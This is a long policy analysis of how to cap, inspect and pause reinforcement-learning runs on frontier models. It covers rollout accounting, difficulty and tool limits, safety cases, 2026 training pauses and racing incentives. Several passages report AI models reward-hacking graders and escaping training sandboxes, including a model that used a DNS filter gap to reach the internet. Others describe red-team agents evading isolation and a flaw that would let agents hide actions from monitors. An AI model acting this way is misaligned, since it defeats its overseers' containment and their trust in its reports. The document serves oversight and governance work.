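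According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's count covers initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification. RL modifies the model, so the updates should count. The summary doesn't settle how to treat the rollouts, and a developer could argue that generating them is ordinary use of a model. A contract that borrows the Californian threshold should therefore include the bottom row of the table.

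### Telling rollouts from customer traffic

To enforce a cap on RL, somebody outside the developer must be able to recognise when RL is happening. This is harder than recognising pretraining because the chips spend much of their time generating rollouts, which is the same work they do when serving customers. In both cases the model reads a prompt and writes tokens, often with the same software. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements that put rollouts at 70% to over 90% of the time in each training step, and their own smaller tests gave 49% and 58%. *ROSE* (2026) proposes lending chips that serve customers to RL when rollouts need more capacity. Someone monitoring the power consumption of such a data centre would have trouble telling which job the chips were doing.

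*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitoring can currently distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) by the pattern of computation, but warns that this distinction may become unreliable as the two converge. RL already makes the distinction difficult, because a monitor that works well on pretraining might detect the weight updates on a few machines but classify the rollouts on all the others as inference. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement, with a small group of machines for updates, a larger group for rollouts and, optionally, a separate cluster for the graders.

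The developer's own records would separate the two much better:

- After an update, the trainer sends new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, while a model that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks. A log of the weight version behind each answer would show the difference.
- Each finished rollout goes to a grader. In Mellum2's case the requests pass through a single gateway, which would be a natural place to count them.
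- The trainer asks for many attempts at the same task at once. Few customers send one prompt 64 times.
- The trainer keeps the reward for each rollout and the probability that the model gave to each token, because it needs both for the update.
- Customers pay for their tokens. If an auditor subtracts billed tokens from all the tokens generated, the developer has to account for the rest.

None of these records is conclusive alone. Network traffic could reveal a transfer of new weights, since 2×10¹¹ parameters at one byte each come to 200 gigabytes. But Gholipour and colleagues list a method that sends only the weights that changed, fewer than 2% at each step, which would reduce the transfer to around 4 gigabytes. The billing comparison leaves a large remainder at any laboratory whose own staff use its models heavily. A developer could also train on real customer sessions, in which case the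 same tokens would be both rollouts and customer traffic. Together, the records would be hard to fake consistently, but the developer holds all of them, so they help only an auditor with access to its systems.

A drafter could avoid having to sort rollouts from customer traffic by capping all computation. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes that governments require reports above 10²⁵ FLOP and set a hard limit, initially 10²⁷ FLOP, on all computation that goes into a model's output, including training and operation. It also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. But the developer could use the allowance however it liked, and 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough for more than 60 of the example runs. The essay also acknowledges that better algorithms might force the limit down over time.

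### What a cap would cost in capability

A developer will want to know how much worse a limit would make its model. Toby Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* is the best starting point. One of the charts he used shows o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising from about 33% to about 66% as RL compute increased a hundredfold. That is about 16 points for each tenfold increase, or five for each doubling. At that rate, capping RL at half the planned compute would lower the score by about five points, and capping it at a tenth would lower it by about 16.

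The developer could recover those points by letting the model think for longer. By Ord's figures, ten times as much RL improves performance about as much as three times as much compute per answer. A developer pays for RL once but pays for longer thinking on every query, so this substitute would be expensive for a company with many users.

The higher cost of an answer might not last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten a year, which would erase a threefold increase in six to eight months. If only one laboratory accepted the cap, it would still trail its rivals, because their costs would fall too. If every laboratory accepted it, costs might fall more slowly, since some of the decline comes from small models that imitate the reasoning of heavily trained ones.

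Epoch AI doubts Ord's slope, which may understate how much a limit on RL would reduce performance. It points to a study of RL methods, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which the best method's curve rose more than twice as steeply as a standard method's. If frontier laboratories now have methods that good, halving RL would lower performance by about ten points instead of five. The study also found that methods level off at different heights, and that some that perform better with little compute perform worse with a lot. A developer under a cap could switch to whichever method did best within it and recover part of the loss.

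The cost of a cap also depends on where the model is on its curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits an S-shape, and near the top of an S a cap would cost almost nothing. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that this levelling off usually comes late, beyond the compute that most developers can afford. Before that point a simpler formula works well:

R(C) = R₀ + B log(C / C_ref),

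where R is the score, C is the RL compute, R₀ is the score at a reference amount C_ref, and B is the slope. Each halving of compute then costs the same number of points. The paper could predict mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute it had fitted, but coding and planning scores varied more. A confident forecast of what a tenfold cut would do to a coding model therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

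Readers of the version posted as *How well does RL scale?* (2025) raised objections that suggest limiting RL would sacrifice more capability. One argued, much as Epoch AI does, that beyond some point no amount of thinking makes up for missing RL. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking productive, and said most of its benefit came from this. Another commenter expected RL to scale better as laboratories bought more and better environments, and guessed that it would need a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, rather than the millionfold increase Ord had estimated. A third pointed out that models can learn certain skills only in RL environments. AIME scores would understate the loss of those skills, which may be the ones customers pay most for.

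Ord's analysis also helps in deciding where to set a cap. Once RL and pretraining each take half of a model's compute, increasing RL compute tenfold multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached about that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. A cap at ten times a laboratory's present RL compute would therefore have no effect until its budget had grown several times. A cap below the present level would limit capability immediately, and rivals would gain most from ignoring a cap set that low.

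### Limiting difficulty

*We need to RL less* proposed training on tasks that the model passes in about four tries, instead of tasks it almost always fails. If p is the pass rate and the model makes n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hard task with a pass rate of 1.5%, and for an easier one with a pass rate of 25%, this gives

1 − 0.985⁶⁴ ≈ 62% in 64 attempts,

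1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68% in 4 attempts.

The developer has about the same chance of seeing a success on either task, but it runs 16 times as many rollouts on the hard one. An easier task therefore produces some learning with less compute, though it is unclear how much the model learns from it.

A commenter on the post offered a hypothetical in which ten easy environments together add as much capability as one hard environment but only a tenth as much misalignment. The commenter invented these numbers and knew of no study that would confirm or refute them.

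If they were right, the developer would save compute but spend more on environments. Suppose a hard task costs $1,000 to build and, by Mechanize's estimate, $2,400 in compute, and that the compute covers 64 rollouts. Ten easy tasks with four rollouts each would cost $10,000 to build and $1,500 to run, more than three times as much in total. This probably overstates the cost, since a developer can make a hard task easy by adding a hint.

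A difficulty limit should help most where graders are imperfect, because on easier tasks honest successes outnumber the cheats that RL would otherwise reinforce. But developers can easily get round it. If the rule sets a minimum average pass rate, they can mix hard tasks with trivial ones. If it sets a minimum for each task but doesn't fix when to measure, they can wait until the model has improved. They can also raise the pass rate at the start of RL without changing the tasks, using the method in *CoScale-RL* (2026). It collects more worked solutions to problems the model can't solve, fine-tunes the model on them, and starts RL on each problem only once the model can solve it. Whether this counts as evasion depends on why hard tasks are harmful. If the harm comes from repeated failure, fine-tuning the model first does prevent it.

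A bad grader can also help a developer meet the limit. Suppose the model solves a task honestly 1.5% of the time but finds a cheat that works in a quarter of its attempts. The recorded pass rate is about 26%, so the task counts as easy even though the model rarely solves it honestly. A sensible rule would therefore count, for each task at each update, only the successes that pass a separate check for cheating. Developers could supply these figures fairly easily, since some of the methods in Gholipour and colleagues' survey already keep a history of rewards for every prompt.

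### Limiting length and tools

Unlike the other limits, a limit on tools reduces the harm a model can do while it trains. An agent without internet access can't break into another company's systems, whatever its grader rewards. Limits on length cut short the long, failing attempts that 1a3orn suspects teach models never to give up. They also give people less to read when they check a rollout.

Rollouts tend to get longer during training without anyone intending it. In the discussion of his essay, Ord points out that the average response of DeepSeek's R1 grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If length grows in step with the number of updates, a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. One commenter suggested controlling the length for this reason, so a length limit might make RL on short tasks more efficient. But a model that has only practised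 ten-minute jobs will probably be worse at the day-long jobs that laboratories hope to sell.

A developer can get round a limit on rollout length by cutting a long job into a chain of short rollouts, each starting from notes left by the one before, so the limit has to apply to the whole job. A list of permitted tools has a similar weakness, because a command line counts as one tool and can run almost any program. OpenAI's incident in September 2026, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, suggests measuring what leaves the sandbox. The developer could log every outside connection and treat any unapproved one as a breach, whichever tool made it. This would reduce capability relatively little, since the developer can replace many live services with copies that run inside the sandbox. These copies can cost up to about $300,000, the figure Barber and Denain report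 for a faithful imitation of a commercial product.

### Training small specialists instead of the largest model

*We need to RL less* also suggested giving the largest model very little RL and using smaller, heavily RL-trained models for programming. A rule based on this suggestion would cap the RL compute used on each model, with lower caps for larger models. This would avoid putting the strongest pressure to score well on the model with the broadest knowledge.

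Using small models would reduce performance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied the amount of pretraining in a controlled setting and found that how well a model predicted text before RL strongly predicted its pass rate afterward. A specialist built on a weaker base should therefore end up weaker. Extra rollouts make up for some of this, because a model with a tenth of the active parameters can do ten times as many for the same compute. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would make up for the weaker base at the frontier.

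The rule has two large gaps. First, the developer can train a specialist by RL and then fine-tune the large model on the specialist's solutions, which gives the large model many of the same habits with no RL of its own. Removing the solutions that cheat may not prevent this, since the model in the perfect-labels experiment learned to hack from clean solutions. Second, the developer can let the large model direct a team of specialists. The combined system would have both the broad knowledge and the heavy training. The specialists would have the tools, but they would at least be less capable of a serious attack than a heavily trained large model. A drafter would also have to define "small", since some models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token, and their size depends on which weights one counts.

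### A quality bar for environments

A quality bar forbids training on an environment until the developer has shown that the environment's grader rewards the intended work. This limit most directly addresses the cause with the best evidence, which is that models learn to cheat where cheating is rewarded. The main drawback is the time spent on checking, but the developer also benefits because less training is wasted on tricks that customers don't want.

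The best single measure is probably the share of passing rollouts that a careful reader judges to be cheating. It weights each flaw by how often the model exploits it, which is also how often RL reinforces it. It works less well for flaws the model hasn't discovered yet, so reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of the environments. If 2% of the environments have a loophole that reviewers would recognise, a sample of 150 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰). Sets with more flaws need far smaller samples. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited had a flaw of some kind, though it had picked tasks that models often failed. At that rate, a sample of ten would almost certainly include a faulty task (1 − 0.406¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%).

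A developer could nominally meet the bar by choosing which rollouts the reviewers read, or by fixing only the loopholes on a published list. It could also penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, which might teach the model to cheat in ways that reviewers don't notice. The reviewers should therefore draw the sample themselves, from rollouts that the developer hasn't used to train the model against its monitor.

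Any certificate of quality would also go out of date quickly, because developers replace tasks the model has mastered, and a model that improves during a run may find loopholes it missed at the start. Instead of capping total compute, a rule could use it to schedule inspections, requiring a fresh sample after every 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, with all rollouts counted. The example run would need 16 samples. Developers would have less reason to underreport compute than under a cap, because reaching the next threshold would trigger an inspection rather than end the run.

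## Pausing a training run and deciding when it may restart

Inspecting a run after every 10²⁴ FLOP is only worthwhile if a bad result can stop the run, and then somebody has to decide when it may start again. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused RL twice and held back a model it had planned to release. In the same period, Anthropic paused some of its environments and later postponed the pretraining of its next flagship. In each case the developer set its own conditions for going ahead and judged for itself whether it had met them.

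### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes several pauses. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then cleared the other workloads one by one. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment" and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that OpenAI could see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked before scaling up.

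What triggered the pause is unclear. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its then-unreleased Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, uses that word for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later its *Path to Astra* (2026) described the halt as following the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't tell whether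 the written threshold would have stopped the training without the attack.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The requirements included stronger isolation for any code a model writes, and network barriers that still hold if one service fails. OpenAI also began to monitor all RL that involves tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither post names the person or committee that approved the restart. Four days after the restart, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The restart therefore depended on better safeguards, not on the danger having passed. That is reasonable, since a model doesn't lose its skills during a pause, but the decision then depends entirely on how well someone can judge the safeguards.

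*Path to Astra* reports tests in which OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a training run can contain millions of rollouts. A model that attacks in 3% of cases would still get through 100 tests without an attack about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Even at a thousandth of that rate, a million rollouts on similar tasks would produce about 30 attacks.

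### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and all tool use by its most capable models. It said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing. It abandoned the affected run and planned a fresh one.

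OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents red-team its research environments by trying to break out of them. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI had left a few services connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes its finding that "almost every one" had vulnerabilities. OpenAI patched the flaws and restarted on the condition that its frontier models train without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

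This is better restart evidence than OpenAI published in August, because the red team attacked the kind of barrier that had just failed. But OpenAI reported only that it had found no easy way online that would also have escaped its monitoring, which does not rule out difficult routes or easy ones that monitoring would detect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

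OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For the three weeks before that, anyone relying on the September announcement would have believed that training was still on hold.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited it as an example of a model that the company was holding back to meet its safety standards. Holding back a release protects customers, but it doesn't stop the developer from training the model further or using it internally. The case also complicates restart decisions, because good results for one version are apparently weak evidence about the new version that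 an RL run produces. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the previous Astra its most aligned model, largely because it stayed within its scope so well.

### Anthropic's paused environments and delayed pretraining

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations over the summer and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Pausing by environment interrupts less training than stopping all RL on a model. It also fits the evidence that models learn to cheat from particular environments. But it protects only against environments that the developer has already recognised as risky, and one that looks harmless may have a leaky grader.

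On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer delay. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains the delay by arguing that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely, though it calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

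*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). The delay was therefore still in effect in early December, with no fixed end.

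A delay to pretraining restrains RL only indirectly. It postpones RL on the next generation of models, but Anthropic can meanwhile do unlimited RL on its existing ones. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after deciding on the delay.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, but Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. A fixed wait is easier to check than one that lasts until the developer is satisfied, but it expires whether or not anyone has learned anything from it.

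### Building a safety case for a training run

"Until we are satisfied" becomes a firmer condition if the developer has to write down what would satisfy it. One way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training as part of development. Suppose a developer has stopped an RL run because an agent escaped its sandbox. A safety case for restarting it could have these parts:

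1. The claim is what the developer wants a reviewer to accept, for example that no agent will gain access to an outside computer during the next 10²⁴ FLOP of this run. "The run is safe" would be too vague to test.
2. The argument splits the claim into steps. Agents can't get out of the sandbox. If one does, a monitor will notice and the run will stop before the agent reaches anything important. The graders don't reward attempts to escape.
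3. Each step needs its own evidence, such as red-team attacks on the sandbox, replays of old incidents, timed shutdown drills and a sample of rollouts that people have read for cheating.
4. The assumptions are whatever the evidence takes for granted. Here the developer assumes that the model won't become much better at escaping than the red team's agents, and that it won't learn to disguise its reasoning.
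5. The reviewer looks for gaps and accepts the case, rejects it or asks for more evidence.

In OpenAI's September incident, the monitor worked but the shutdown failed, which shows why every step needs evidence. OpenAI's August rules expected staff to pause a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert had top priority, the run should have stopped about 45 minutes after the breach, but it continued for about two hours after that. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having a working switch, but somebody still has to give the order.

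In July 2026 OpenAI described replaying situations in which an internal model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Such replays are useful evidence that a developer has dealt with known failures, but much weaker evidence about new ones, like the DNS gap that a model found two months later.

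The steps may also fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent escapes in one run out of 100 and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses half of the agents that actually get out, an escape goes unnoticed in one run out of 200. The flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions is a reason to doubt that the failures are independent.

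### OpenAI's proposed requirements and their critics

On 28 September, during its second pause, the company proposed in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical guidelines, which cover RL training but not internal or external deployment:

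- Developers should clean their training tasks with both AI agents and manual review, and adjust graders to penalise reward hacking.
- They should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which a run may not proceed.
- Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.
- Developers should attack their own sandboxes with saved copies of the model in training, and keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
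- A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it leads to harm.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes the organisational rules. Several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

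The vetoes are a good idea because one doubtful reviewer can stop a run. The acknowledgement rule would not have stopped the run in the September incident, because a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. A safer version would pause the run when the alert arrives and require a reason to continue.

OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, and describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An RL run fits that definition badly because it keeps changing the system, so a case written before the restart is about a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer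 could limit this problem by making each case expire after a set amount of training, at the same points as the inspections.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although its safety case had recently been completed. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the main dangers. A laboratory that wants to restart a large training run has an even stronger motive to assume that restarting is safe. One precaution is to pay a second team to write the case against restarting, and to give the reviewer both cases.

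### What monitoring and waiting cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, with large differences between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats this as a 20% increase in compute during development, which overstates it, because the percentage applies only to the generation of rollouts and other inference. In the example run from the previous section, generating rollouts took 4×10²⁴ of the 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Monitoring would add

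0.2 × (4×10²⁴) = 8×10²³ FLOP,

or 5% of the total. The cost in chip time is higher. If rollouts occupy 70 to 90% of the time in each training step, and the monitors use chips about as efficiently as the model does, monitoring adds 14 to 18%. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers.

In return, OpenAI gets much earlier warning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. An attack that took ten minutes would be over before such an alert.

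Waiting probably hurts a laboratory more than monitoring does. An eleven-day pause would add about 15% to the example run, which takes 75 days on 20,000 chips. The developer can use the chips for alignment work or for customers in the meantime, but the model still comes out later. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Neither Amodei nor OpenAI gives a dollar figure for the delay in these statements.

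### Writing a pause rule

A contract or regulation can't rely on a developer to choose sensible conditions in the middle of an emergency. It has to settle at least five things in advance. The 2026 pauses show what developers do when nobody outside has settled them:

| Part of the rule | What happened in 2026 | What a stricter rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability; later, an agent reached the internet | A written list of events, including any unapproved outside connection and any capability threshold the developer can't rule out |
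| Scope | RL on the latest models "intended for deployment"; later, most work on the most capable models | Every run that shares the faulty sandbox, environment or grader, or that continues from the same weights |
| Evidence for restart | New requirements in place; later, patches and red-teaming | A safety case with a successful shutdown drill and a repeat of the attack that caused the pause |
| Decision-maker | The developer | A person with no responsibility for the release date, and an outside reviewer who can refuse |
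| Publication | OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days afterwards | Notice of the start, scope and end of a pause, each within a few days |

The trigger for a pause should include cases where the developer can't rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI acted on such a doubt in August, more than three weeks before it confirmed the capability. A rule that required confirmation would have let training continue during those weeks. But a very sensitive trigger would stop runs constantly, and staff would learn to explain the alerts away. It would help to start with a short automatic stop that becomes a full pause only if the developer can't explain the event within a day.

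Smaller runs are the hardest part of the scope to settle. OpenAI had good reason to let them continue in August, since a developer needs some training to test its repairs. But ten runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, each starting from the weights the last one produced, amount to one run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule should therefore count all the compute spent on a model and its descendants during the pause, and allow perhaps 1% of the paused run's compute budget for tests, which is 1.6×10²³ FLOP for the example run. The developer could still move people and chips to another model, or to pretraining, unless the scope covers those too.

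Who decides matters most, because every other part of the rule requires judgement. Under the process OpenAI described in November, each stage of development needs a safety review. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. The committee is further from the product teams than the research managers are, but all these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. METR and Redwood had enough access to find serious flaws, but training resumed without them verifying the repairs. Giving outside reviewers like these the power to refuse a restart would delay the developer somewhat. They would also need a deadline, or a slow reviewer could stop a company's training indefinitely.

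### What outsiders can check

techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day when pretraining begins. A laboratory might also start late because its chips arrived late or its data wasn't ready, and it would then have every reason to call the delay caution. The timing invites suspicion too, since Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

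The same critic supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share-offering prospectus, filed on 26 October, which said the company had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the critic accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. That risk gives the company an external incentive to report the delay truthfully, but securities law protects investors and doesn't require the delay to make anyone safer. As the critic quotes it, the prospectus gave only the theft of weights as the reason, while the essay added alignment.

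Developers could make their pauses easier to believe by giving an outside party the planned start date and compute budget of each large run before it begins. An auditor could then compare the plan with the cluster's logs to see whether the weight updates had stopped, which other runs had used the chips, and when training resumed. To learn why the developer had paused, the auditor would also need the safety case and the internal messages from the weeks before the decision.

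## How rivals respond when one laboratory slows down

A laboratory that pauses a training run gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to back an international way of slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that competition was too intense for any laboratory to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training that year without a binding promise from anyone else.

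### A payoff table for two laboratories

Suppose two equally good laboratories share a market worth 12, in any unit, and each must decide whether to restrain its RL or race. If they move at the same speed, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 11 and the other gets 1. Racing is also dangerous, and each laboratory that races adds an expected loss of 3 to its own result and 3 to its rival's. With these invented numbers, the payoffs are as follows (A's comes first in each cell):

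| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −2 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 0, although each would get 6 if both restrained.

The problem arises because a laboratory that races gains 5 in market share but bears only 3 of the danger, while its rival bears the other 3. A penalty of 3 for racing would remove the problem by making restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Making a racing laboratory compensate its rival for the danger would also work, since the racer would then bear the full loss of 6. A smaller reward for being ahead would work too. If a lone racer took 8 of the market instead of 11, it would gain 2 from racing and lose 3 to the danger.

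The penalty has to apply to both laboratories. If only A faces it, A restrains and B races, which leaves A with −2 and B with 8.

### Gan's model of three laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how large these forces might be. Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose a research share, the fraction of their computing power used to make models more capable. Frontier RL would count towards this share. Another 5% of computing power goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

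A laboratory with a higher research share finishes sooner but has less time for safety research. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophes such as loss of control. The hazard rises with a model's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%. A laboratory that finishes a year before two rivals who finish together wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three finish together.

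Laboratory n's payoff is

U_n = S × e^(−rT_n) × (B + Πp_n),

where S is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, T_n is the number of months until laboratory n finishes, and r is the monthly discount rate. B is what each surviving laboratory is worth without the prize, Π is the value of the prize, and p_n is the laboratory's chance of winning it. By going faster, a laboratory finishes earlier and improves its own p_n, but it lowers S for everyone.

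Gan then calculates how much cumulative hazard one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For each of N racing laboratories, the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly the prize depends on finishing early and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. If one rule moved all three laboratories together, nobody would gain or lose ground in the contest and the whole danger would count. The threshold would then be just r, or 0.25%. A racing laboratory therefore refuses many delays that would benefit all three.

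In the main calculation, racing laboratories put 50% of their compute into research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts the research share to 0.06%, which lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 5.8%. Progress continues under this rule only because the laboratories' total compute doubles every six months.

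Milder rules achieve much less. If a rule may delay the finish by at most a year, it can reduce the probability of catastrophe only to 47%. Halving every laboratory's research share to 25% delays the finish by only about four months and leaves the probability at 66%, because each laboratory reaches the later stages with more compute.

Gan also calculates what happens if every laboratory must devote 25% of its compute to safety while the race continues. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, but the laboratories offset part of the reduction by putting all their remaining compute into research and none into serving customers. Adding a common rule on research lowers the probability to 4.1%.

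More competitors make the race faster. In Gan's calculation, two laboratories would put 11% of their compute into research, and four would put in 95%, the most they can. According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result, with resources shifting towards speed when a fixed pool is split among more developers. A 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

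### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan fixes one laboratory's research share at a low level and lets the other two respond. The last column below applies Gan's contest formula to the resulting finishing dates.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one laboratory restrained | Catastrophe, all three restrained | Restrained laboratory's chance of the prize |
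|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

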